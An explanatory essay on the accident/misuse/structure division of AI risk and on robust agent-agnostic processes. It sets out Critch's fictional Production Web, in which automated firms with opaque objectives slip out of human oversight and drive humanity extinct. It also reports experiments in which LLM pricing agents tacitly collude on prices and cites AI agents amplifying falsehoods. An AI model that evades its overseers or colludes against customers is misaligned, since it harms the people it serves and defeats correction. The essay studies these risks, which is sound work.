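# Robust agent-agnostic processes and the division of AI risk into accident, misuse and structure

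## What do accident, misuse and structure mean, and what is a robust agent-agnostic process?

Researchers and policymakers often divide the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into accident, misuse and structural risks. Accident risk is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from people using an AI system unethically, most clearly with malicious intent. Structural risk comes from the incentives and environment in which people build and use AI, and would stay largely the same if one agent behaved differently. An agent, in this literature, is anything that makes choices and acts on them: a person, a company, a state, and perhaps an AI system.

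A robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a process among several agents that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the term in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 essay on the web forum LessWrong. A price war may be an example, since it matters little which shop cuts its prices first when the others must follow or lose their customers.

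How RAAPs relate to the older division is an open question. They may be a subtype of structural risk, since both ideas put less weight on the role of any single agent. They may cut across the categories, so that the same process can underlie an accident in one case and an act of misuse in another. Or they may show that the division itself is breaking down. It developed around people who act and the machines they use, and it may no longer sort cases well once AI systems act as agents.

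### Accident and misuse

The division began with two parts, accident and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a machine-learning paper, gave an early definition of accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of an AI system. It sorted accidents by cause: designers may give the system the wrong objective, or one that takes too many resources to evaluate often, or the system may behave badly while it is still learning. For misuse, lawyers and policy researchers have tended to cite a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and others on the malicious use of AI. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper that lists accident, misuse and structural risks, cites that report for misuse.

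In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay for the security and law site Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) wrote that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become the prevailing approach by early 2019. Their examples of misuse are forged video or audio for political disruption and small drones that work as flying bombs. Their example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Each kind of risk had its own research programme. People worried about misuse discussed reviewing AI research before publication to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Those worried about accidents tried to make systems easier to understand and less likely to fail in new circumstances.

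Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the division into accident and misuse was useful but incomplete. They argued that both categories tend to direct attention to a harm's proximate cause, the last step in the causal chain, whether that is the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. Policy then concentrates on the same step, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. But the chain is often much longer, and earlier steps may offer better opportunities to intervene.

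Dafoe was more explicit about responsibility in a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. He wrote that accident and misuse both place responsibility on a person or group who could have averted the harm by being better motivated, more cautious or more competent. He also slightly narrowed the definition of an accident to unintended harms that the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. The 2019 definition has no such condition, so it covers failures that no developer could have anticipated, which the 2020 definition may exclude.

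### Structure, and the railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate the missing category with the outbreak of the First World War. The armies of 1914 depended on millions of conscripts, and the general staffs could bring them to the front only by rail, on interlocking schedules. The record for a single line was eight trains a day in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, and by 1914 the figure was 40, according to a passage from the historian Martin van Creveld quoted in Derrick's talk for the UK National Archives, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. Stopping halfway through mobilising would have thrown a government's whole plan into disorder, while waiting risked meeting an enemy already in the field. The National Archives' *Timetable mobilisation* adds that the strategists shared a rule against improvisation and became "prisoners to their own timetables".

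On this reading, even governments that wanted only to defend themselves had reason to mobilise early and completely. The railways therefore made a general war more likely, and the explanation does not depend on any malfunction or misuse of them.

Historians dispute this reading. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that railway timetables "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen. Derrick contrasts this with the view that the conflicting alliances led to war, with the railways as a catalyst. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge the debate and use the case only to show that a technology could do harm in this way, which is as much as a contested example can support. Derrick's account also complicates their use of the case. The German army demanded and got new lines, stations and junctions for the land war it expected, including very long platforms in villages near the French and Belgian borders. In the decades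 before 1914, identifiable people made the timetables that left statesmen so little room that summer.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives of a situation, a sense they take from social science, where structure is usually contrasted with agency. They separate it from accident and misuse by asking what would have to change to reduce the risk. For misuse, it is a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, and for an accident, it is an engineer's patience, competence or caution. In both cases, a change in one agent could significantly lower the chance of harm. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically the same. Whether this holds in a given situation needs separate argument.

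Dafoe later gives the example of the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame these harms on the negligence or malice of any one person or group, or to find a moment shortly before the harm when somebody could have intervened.

Categories similar to structure have since appeared under other names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and notes that one risk may fall into several categories. Its systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. This description overlaps with the idea of structural risk but doesn't mention incentives or changing one agent.

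### Two directions of influence

Zwetsloot and Dafoe divide the structural perspective into two questions: how AI affects structure, and how structure affects AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI's effect on structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state keeping a second-strike capability, meaning weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. AI could help a rival collect and process data well enough to track missiles, submarines and command systems that were previously secure. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI would have raised the risk of war even if no AI system were used in the fighting. They write that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen". They also suggest that, through similar mechanisms, AI may give attackers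 an advantage over defenders in cyber operations, strengthen monopolies by increasing returns to scale, encourage firms to replace labour with capital, or erode privacy by making personal data cheaper to collect and sell.

Their example of structure's effect on AI is a crash in early 2018, when a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a person. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that overly sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cuts to the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would still have faced these career and market pressures.

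Within one country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change such pressures through regulation and liability rules that bind every competitor. Countries have no higher authority that could do the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who knew that autonomous weapons carry a significant accident risk but still thought the United States might adopt them if adversaries gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

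In a later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone give the two directions plainer labels: "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, as in the nuclear case, and AI risks with structural causes, as in the Uber case. They also stress that structure is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk. Much of the disagreement over where RAAPs belong depends on whether "structural" refers to a perspective or a class of events.

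### Critch's definition

Critch's essay, published on 31 March 2021, describes ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single human or machine agency causing it. "Multipolar" in his title refers to a world with several AI-enabled powers rather than one dominant power. He asks readers to look for processes with "a robust tendency to play out irrespective of which agents execute which steps".

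His first example is a harmless one, a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted and wanders off, the rest keep going and that person tries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because the group needs leaders and followers, but it matters little who fills either role. The people at the front choose the path and those at the back mostly follow, and who is at the front may change several times on the way.

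A RAAP must be both robust and agent-agnostic, and a process can have one property without the other. A firm whose founder personally corrects every departure from the plan is robust against ordinary disturbances, but it is not agent-agnostic because it depends entirely on the founder. A queue is agent-agnostic, since anyone can stand anywhere in it, but it is not robust if a shower of rain breaks it up for good. Critch suspects that the robustness usually comes from a control loop, which uses feedback to bring the process back on course after a disturbance.

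Someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to separate that person from it. Critch thinks something similar may be true of dangerous processes involving AI. Aligning or shutting down one system or company might not stop them, and might even be harder than changing the arrangements under which all the companies operate. He offers this as a belief, and the restaurant example is weak evidence for it.

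The arrangements matter because, in Critch's account, they make RAAPs more or less likely to arise. He borrows the term "field" from sociology, where it means roughly a social arena where observers explain people's behaviour by the processes around them. The rules of interaction create fields, and fields give rise to RAAPs. Avoiding unsafe RAAPs is therefore a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. Critch chooses not to treat the processes themselves as agents because he thinks doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth.

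Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch credits with input on the concept, wrote in a comment under the essay that "agent-agnostic" refers to settings in which roles, such as producer and consumer in a market, explain the major decisions better than particular agents do. In such settings, an analyst should ask whether there are monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the regulated firms are likely to capture their regulator, and whether unions exist. One firm's behavior would not be a sufficient explanation.

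Gilbert's gloss differs somewhat from Critch's definition, which concerns what would happen if other agents took the steps. Gilbert's standard is which explanation is better, and that can be a matter of degree, because roles may explain most of an outcome while one participant's character explains the rest.

### The Production Web

Critch's main example of a harmful RAAP is a fictional story, the Production Web, which he tells in several versions. In version 1a, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistant software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work. Companies that hold back from using it begin to fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry and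 sometimes replaces even chief executives.

The mostly automated companies then start to trade with one another. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, forming a network that can run without outside input. One company develops an engineering assistant that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of these companies.

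Each company loosely aims to maximise production in its industry. Its true objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters shaped by early training on business practices. People dispute whether this makes the story one of misalignment, meaning an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developer or user did not intend. Goods become very cheap. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they move to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Antitrust law offers little help because it is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too involved in meeting basic needs for anyone to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually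 run out, and humanity goes extinct.

Critch then rewrites the story twice, changing who does what and when.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that software takes over first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Assistant that comes later | Engineering | Management | Engineering |
| Banks | Companies abandon them for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some banks automate and keep pace |
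| Governments | They lose track of the companies | As in 1a | They demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones give way or fall behind |
| End | Human extinction | Human extinction | Human extinction |

In version 1c, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find no way to do so short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

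In every version, automation increases and human control shrinks until people no longer exist. Competitive pressure to produce is behind all of them, and Critch identifies this pressure as the RAAP. The result is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and no matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do.

These are thought experiments, and Critch wrote the same ending into each of them. They illustrate his definition, but they are not evidence that real competition would lead to that ending from so many starting points. A reviewer on LessWrong, who otherwise thought the essay among the most important on its subject, objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Large firms can remain inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. The reviewer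 expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most such factors, but until someone does that work, the robustness of the Production Web remains an assumption.

A RAAP is not harmful by definition, and Critch writes that "not all RAAPs are bad". He endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's 2019 proposal for market-like competition to supply regulatory solutions to AI risks, and reads it as an attempt to set up a RAAP that would protect society. He also points to high-reliability organisations, sociologists' term for bodies such as air traffic control that run hazardous operations with very few serious failures. Much of their safety comes from procedures that do not depend on who is on duty. When one controller's shift ends, another takes over the same screen and follows the same rules.

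## How can one tell whether a process survives a change of agents?

Every shift change in air traffic control is a small test of whether the process survives a change of agents. Critch's definition and his ideas about prevention suggest three checks for harmful processes, though he doesn't describe a test in this form.

The swap check changes who fills the roles, for example which shop cuts its prices first. The removal check takes out one agent, or alters its behaviour, and leaves the others unchanged. The incentive check keeps the same agents but changes what they gain or lose from their actions, perhaps through a tax or a rule that binds every firm. A RAAP gives nearly the same outcome under the first two checks and a different one under the third.

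The swap and removal checks make up a replacement test, which asks whether the harm would still occur if someone changed an agent, removed it or replaced it. The incentive check is also needed, because an outcome can survive a change of agents for reasons unrelated to any process among them. Fishing crews will catch nothing in a lake without fish, whoever is in the boats and whatever fish sell for. In an overfished lake, each crew has a reason to take more before the others do, and a quota that binds all of them could save the stock.

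The answer also depends on two choices that the tester should make in advance. The first is which replacement agents to consider. No process survives every possible swap (even a price war would end if charities took over all the shops), so a process can be agent-agnostic only across some range of agents. The second is how precisely to describe the outcome, since "prices fall" will remain true under many more changes of agent than "prices fall by a third within a month".

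The removal check alters only one agent, and a process that survives a change in any single agent may still stop if all of them change at once. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch suggests two ways to intervene in the Production Web, his story of automated companies that gradually displace people. One is to give all the agents strong preferences against human marginalisation and extinction, and the other is to reduce competitive pressure and make the companies' dealings more cooperative. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

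### Control loops

A thermostat is a control loop. It turns on the heating when a room falls below a set temperature, so opening a window cools the room only for a while. Critch expects to find such loops behind most RAAPs, and wonders whether "resilient" would be a better word than "robust".

His main example is competition to produce. If one firm slows down, its customers go to faster rivals, the rivals expand, and total production recovers, even if nobody intends it to. An observer who has found this loop can predict that faster ways of working will replace slower ones, without knowing which firm or job will be affected first.

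This would explain why a RAAP gives different results under the three checks. Removing one firm is a disturbance that the loop corrects. A change in incentives can weaken the loop itself, much as a new thermostat setting changes the temperature the room returns to.

Feedback can also work by reinforcement. Critch suggests that building tightly coupled systems, in which trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, is itself a RAAP, because tight couplings often need more tight couplings to patch their problems. Each step makes the next more likely, and the process has no fixed course to return to.

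Competition also doesn't always push in the same direction. Critch counts a race among AI companies to lower their safety standards as a RAAP, since a company that keeps its standards falls behind. But he also cites later policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle, and concluded that competition would probably work differently across industries. To predict the direction of a competitive process, one has to know what customers, investors and regulators reward in that industry.

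### An illustration with ten firms

A small model with invented numbers shows how the checks work. Ten firms start with equal shares of a market. Firms that automate their decisions grow by 10% each period. Firms that have people check each decision don't grow at all. If k firms keep human checks, their joint share of the market after t periods is

k / (k + (10 − k) × 1.1^t)

Suppose one firm keeps its human checks and the other nine automate. After 20 periods, each automated firm is about 6.7 times its original size, and the human-checked firm's share has fallen from 10% to about 1.6%. The result is the same whichever firm keeps its human checks, so the process passes the swap check. It also passes the removal check, because one firm's decision not to automate barely affects the growth of the other nine.

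Even a large majority of abstaining firms only delays the result. If nine of the ten firms keep human checks, their combined market share is still about 57% after 20 periods, but it falls below half after about 23 and to 7% after 50. The process is avoided only if all ten abstain. In this model, one firm is therefore enough to start the process, and no firm can stop it alone once two have automated.

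The incentive check is to see what happens if a tax removes the whole growth advantage or a law requires human checks everywhere. All firms then grow at the same rate, so market shares don't change.

The model passes the swap check partly because its firms are identical apart from one choice, but large firms may be less replaceable than small ones. If a human-checked firm starts with half the market and automated rivals share the rest, it still has about 13% after 20 periods, though it falls below 1% after 50. Before then it might persuade a government to change the rules, which a firm with 1.6% of the market could hardly do.

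The model also measures only market share. The human-checked firm's output stays the same while the market grows much larger. Whether its loss of share is harmful depends on things the model leaves out, such as whether suppliers and investors abandon a firm once it becomes relatively small.

### What if markets are less efficient?

The reviewer on LessWrong who doubted that firms always make the most efficient change was, in effect, questioning the 10% growth advantage. Real markets could depart from it in several ways, which affect the result differently.

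The advantage might be small. If automated firms grow by 2% a period instead of 10%, the lone human-checked firm still has about 7% of the market after 20 periods and takes about 96 periods to fall to 1.6%. Its share still falls, but people have nearly five times as long to respond. The advantage might also be temporary. If it disappears after ten periods, the firm's share stops falling at about 4%. If customers turn against automation strongly enough for human-checked firms to grow faster, those firms gain market share instead.

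In all these cases the outcome is still the same whichever of the equal firms abstains. The objection does more to weaken the claim that automation will win, and any prediction of how soon. But it can also weaken agent-agnosticism, because a firm that can survive for decades without being efficient is freer to follow its owners' or managers' preferences.

Some evidence suggests that automation doesn't guarantee growth. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude lost money over the month, partly by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models and a second AI agent as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system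 lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Both trials took place in 2025, and AI systems have improved since, so the results are a poor guide to what automated firms could earn now. But they suggest that the advantage of automation may depend on whether customers try to exploit the system.

### Pricing algorithms

Researchers can't rerun an economy with different firms, but they can do something close to this with pricing algorithms. They look for tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. The control loop would then work in the opposite direction to a price war, because sellers who expect rivals to answer a price cut with their own have a reason to keep prices high.

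*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports an influential early experiment in which algorithms set prices in a simulated market, mostly with two sellers. The algorithms used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how profitable each action is in each situation. They couldn't communicate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. On average, they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a full monopoly would have earned over competition, depending on the learning settings.

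The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, this response made the original price cut unprofitable. This is a clear example of a control loop correcting a disturbance. The result also changed under a test similar to the incentive check. When the researchers made the algorithms weight future profits much less, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the gap to 16%.

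The result was weaker in the removal check, where an additional firm entered and left the market at random. The extra profit fell below 60%, the largest reduction in any of the main variations. All the sellers used Q-learning, so the experiment tested robustness much better than agent-agnosticism. Some economists also doubt that such prices always reflect a strategy. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites studies in which algorithms that explored too few alternatives produced prices that only looked collusive. The response to the forced price cut is evidence against that explanation in this case.

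The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had no records of which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four markers, including the number of price changes per day and the speed of response to competitors, changed within four weeks (Clark and Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2023). About 20% of stations met this standard.

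Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To account for this, Assad and colleagues used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between price and cost, by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did. They found no increase where only some stations adopted.

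In these small markets the effect fails the removal check, because one station without the software was enough to prevent it. A petrol station that abstains seems to keep prices down for the whole local market, whereas a firm that abstains in the ten-firm model mostly hurts itself. The swap check is harder to apply here because, as Clark and Ershov point out, researchers can't directly observe which algorithm each competitor uses. Nobody knows, therefore, whether the price increase depended on stations having the same software.

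### Language models as sellers

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, make a swap check easier to run, since a researcher can replace one company's model with another's and leave the instructions unchanged. Fish and colleagues ran an early experiment of this type. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they claim to be the first to study experimentally whether LLM pricing agents collude without instructions to do so. Their agents, which used GPT-4, quickly reached prices above the competitive level, but Lee notes that seemingly innocuous changes to the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose.

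Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. They began with a standard model of two sellers, each of whom can keep to a high price or undercut the other. Call a seller's profit D if it undercuts, C if both keep the price high, and N if both compete. Undercutting earns an extra D − C once, but the rival then competes forever, which costs C − N in every later period. Collusion lasts only if both sellers value the next period's profit, relative to this period's, by at least

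(D − C) / (D − N)

With invented profits of 15, 10 and 5, the threshold is 0.5, so a seller who values tomorrow's profit at less than half of today's will undercut. If a rival notices undercutting only half the time, the threshold rises to about 0.67. In this model, one impatient seller is enough to end collusion, and poor data about a rival's prices makes collusion harder to sustain.

The experiments used an open LLM from DeepSeek, with ten runs for each combination of sellers and up to 1,000 periods per run. The researchers set each seller's patience through its instructions and didn't tell it how demand worked. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

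| Two sellers in the experiments of Keppo and colleagues | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One with data on the rival's past prices, one without | $1.58 | 7% |
| One LLM, one Q-learning algorithm that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| One LLM, one Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
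| One larger LLM, one smaller LLM, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |

Most of the differences weakened collusion, as the model predicts, but with a single short-sighted seller, prices fell only about halfway to the competitive level. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, although the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model led and the smaller one followed. Pairs of an LLM and a Q-learning algorithm did not settle within 1,000 periods.

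The short-sighted pairs are hard to classify. Making both sellers short-sighted could count either as changing their incentives, much as an owner does by rewarding managers only for this quarter's profit, or as replacing them with impatient agents. For AI systems whose aims come from a written instruction, there can be little difference between changing an agent and changing its incentives.

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers. Compared with the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, prices were 36% higher with three sellers, 11% higher with four and 3% higher with five, though the five-seller markets never settled. Lee, who uses the same demand formula and parameter values, calculates a lower competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers. The four-seller price was about 23% above that, so the 11% figure probably understates how much collusion survived.

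Lee's own experiment is the most direct swap check so far. Lee put four firms in a market and gave each a cheap model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek. Lee prompted each model to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning coordination, and ran each of eleven model combinations 20 times, for 200 periods a run. The collusion index measures profit over the last 50 periods, with 0 as the competitive level and 1 as full monopoly. A run counted as settled if prices hardly changed during those periods.

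| Market in Lee's experiment | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
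| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

If the outcome in question is near-monopoly profit, the process clearly fails the swap check, because four Claude firms earned most of the monopoly profit and four DeepSeek firms earned about a quarter of it. Mixing models didn't reliably prevent collusion, though. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Markets with Gemini tended to be more collusive than their component models would suggest, perhaps because Gemini always opened at a high price of 3.00. But none of the effects for individual two-model markets remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market on one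 of Lee's tests after this correction.

The answer changes if the outcome is described more loosely, as prices above the competitive level. The average price was above that level, 1.33, in all eleven markets. The GPT firms had a negative index because their prices drifted above the monopoly price and drove customers away, which was bad for customers as well as the firms. On average, the looser outcome survived every swap Lee tried, although half of the runs with one of each model ended close to competition.

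The high prices also seem to have lasted for a different reason than in the Q-learning experiment. After the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude rarely changed their prices. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude only 18%. Lee didn't force any firm to deviate, so the comparison isn't exact, but this looks more like inertia than a control loop. Prices that stay high through inertia may be much easier to disrupt than prices that sellers actively defend.

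There is less evidence from the incentive check. Lee summarises a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of LLMs chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Pairs from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. An instruction not to collude made little difference, while outside enforcement reduced collusion. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to such instructions, so their effect may depend on the model or the market. The enforcement result is what one would expect of a RAAP, but it comes from one laboratory game.

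### Selection among AI systems

In these experiments the researchers chose the models and kept them in place. In a real market, owners could replace a model that earned less than its rivals. Critch expects competition to select for companies or automated organisations that produce things more quickly. Selection can work through growth, as in the ten-firm model, where the faster firms take over the market without any firm changing. It can also work through imitation, which may be quicker with AI systems, since changing a software supplier is usually easier than building a new firm.

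Selection need not favour the systems that cause the most harm. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, the DeepSeek firms priced slightly lower and earned more, with an index of 0.87 against 0.59, so the owners of the Gemini firms would have had a reason to switch to DeepSeek. But if both had switched, their profits and prices would have fallen, because the index was only 0.24 in markets with four DeepSeek firms. This is an inference from separate experiments. Lee didn't let firms switch models, and didn't test markets with three DeepSeek firms and one Gemini firm.

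A single supplier that sold pricing software to every firm in a market might choose differently from individual owners. It could compare whole markets and pick the model that earned its customers the most in total, which was Claude in Lee's single-model markets. Whether a model spread or disappeared would then depend on who made the choice.

A replacement test should also run long enough for selection to act. Suppose a firm replaces its pricing model with a more cautious one and prices fall at once. If the firm then loses money and its owner reinstalls the old model, prices may go back up. Someone who ran the test for only a few weeks would miss that rise and could conclude that the process depends on its agents.

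## Are agent-agnostic processes a kind of structural risk?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective assumes that changing one agent would often leave the risk much the same, an idea similar to the replacement test. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone compare structural risk to the risk of avalanches. Someone who wants to prevent avalanches could try to keep every hiker from setting one off, but there are many hikers and any one of them could do it. Looking at how steep the trails are may work better. In a footnote, they call this "essentially the same idea" as a RAAP. If they are right, "harmful RAAP" is another name for a structural risk.

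One hiker may make little difference to the risk of an avalanche. Suppose 20 hikers cross a slope and each independently has a 10% chance of setting one off. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If one hiker stays home, the chance is still about 86%, and if ten stay home, it is 65%. If all 20 instead took a gentler trail that cut each hiker's chance to 1%, the chance of an avalanche would fall to 18%.

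### A shared counterfactual

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) turns the assumption about single agents into a definition. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to AI that would match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defines structural risks as harms that come from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or its safety controls would not have prevented. The Production Web fits this definition well, since no single manager or piece of software could have stopped it.

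Shah and colleagues also cite Critch's essay as one of their sources for an example of structural risk, the gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities. They add that they would count most harms from failures of multi-multi alignment as structural risks. Critch and David Krueger use that term for the alignment of many AI systems with many people or groups.

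Other writers have linked RAAPs with structure too. Some of Clarke and Whittlestone's examples of AI risks with structural causes are much like the Production Web. In these, competent and well-meaning people gradually hand over control to AI because they would otherwise fall behind economically or militarily. The LessWrong reviewer who questioned Critch's assumption about efficiency still praised the essay for its "structural perspective on alignment". Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, uses research on complex systems to describe dynamics that emerge across a whole system as AI spreads quickly. This is closer to Critch's language of processes than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of incentives is.

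These points support a close connection between agent-agnostic processes and structural risk, but they rest mainly on one shared feature, that changing one agent makes little difference. The two could still differ in other ways.

### What Critch adds

Critch doesn't treat the two ideas as identical. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he lists Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work among the successes of agent-agnostic thinking and calls structural risk "a fairly agent-agnostic perspective". But he adds that they pay little attention to the control loops that make RAAPs more likely to exist and persist.

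The criticism is partly about emphasis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the Uber crash comes close to describing a control loop, because a team that chose caution would have felt pressure to return to the riskier setting. But they don't ask what happens after someone resists that pressure.

The avalanche is different because it has no control loop. The risk on the busy slope is high only because each of many hikers might set off the snow. Rivals can replace firms that leave a market, but nobody replaces ten hikers who stay at home, so the risk stays lower for as long as they are there.

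A RAAP may not need a control loop. Critch writes only that robustness "probably" comes from one, so the loop is his explanation of robustness and not part of his definition. The slope could then count as robust because it has so many hikers. But the hikers don't react to one another, and it is hard to see what process they are carrying out together. In Critch's restaurant example, the walkers do react, since the one who wanders off tries to rejoin the group. Clarke and Whittlestone's footnote therefore seems right about agent-agnosticism but too hasty about the other parts of the concept.

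Agents can also react to one another without forming a control loop. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) describes how a population of AI agents can amplify false beliefs through an information cascade, even if none of them would spread misinformation independently. Each repetition may make a false claim look better supported, so the next agent is more likely to repeat it. It matters little which agent starts the cascade. But a correction after the first few repetitions might end the cascade for good, whereas a control loop would bring the false belief back.

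### Second-strike forces

Nuclear deterrence, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example, is a harder test because the states do react to one another. The concern is strategic stability, which *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) defines narrowly as no country having an incentive to attempt a disarming nuclear first strike, and more broadly as nuclear-armed states not being in military conflict. The narrow definition is about incentives, so the case fits the structural perspective naturally.

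Recent papers add to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of how AI could take away a state's ability to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI might reveal the location of nuclear submarines, creating a "transparent ocean", and pinpoint every mobile missile launcher. A sufficiently good missile defence would similarly undermine retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might disable command systems, or even the nuclear weapons themselves, especially quickly. None of these possibilities shows that second-strike forces are insecure today.

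A simple calculation shows why their loss could matter even between states that only want to defend themselves. Suppose a state loses L if its rival strikes first. If it strikes first itself, it loses F, the damage from whatever retaliation the rival can still manage. If neither strikes, it loses nothing. A state that expects an attack with probability p has an expected loss of pL if it waits, so striking first looks better when

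p > F / L

While both sides' submarines are safe, the loss from retaliation (F = 95) is almost as great as the loss from being struck first (L = 100), so a state would have to be more than 95% sure of an attack before it struck. If each side could find and destroy most of the other's weapons, F might fall to 20 and the threshold to 20%. A much weaker suspicion would then be enough to start a war, even though neither government had become more aggressive.

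In the model, whether a change in one state affects this risk depends on what its rival knows. If state A secretly resolves never to strike first, state B's estimate of p doesn't change, and neither does its reason to strike. If A could prove its resolve, p would fall to zero, and B would have no reason to strike, since it acts only out of fear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example therefore satisfies their assumption only as long as restraint is hard to prove.

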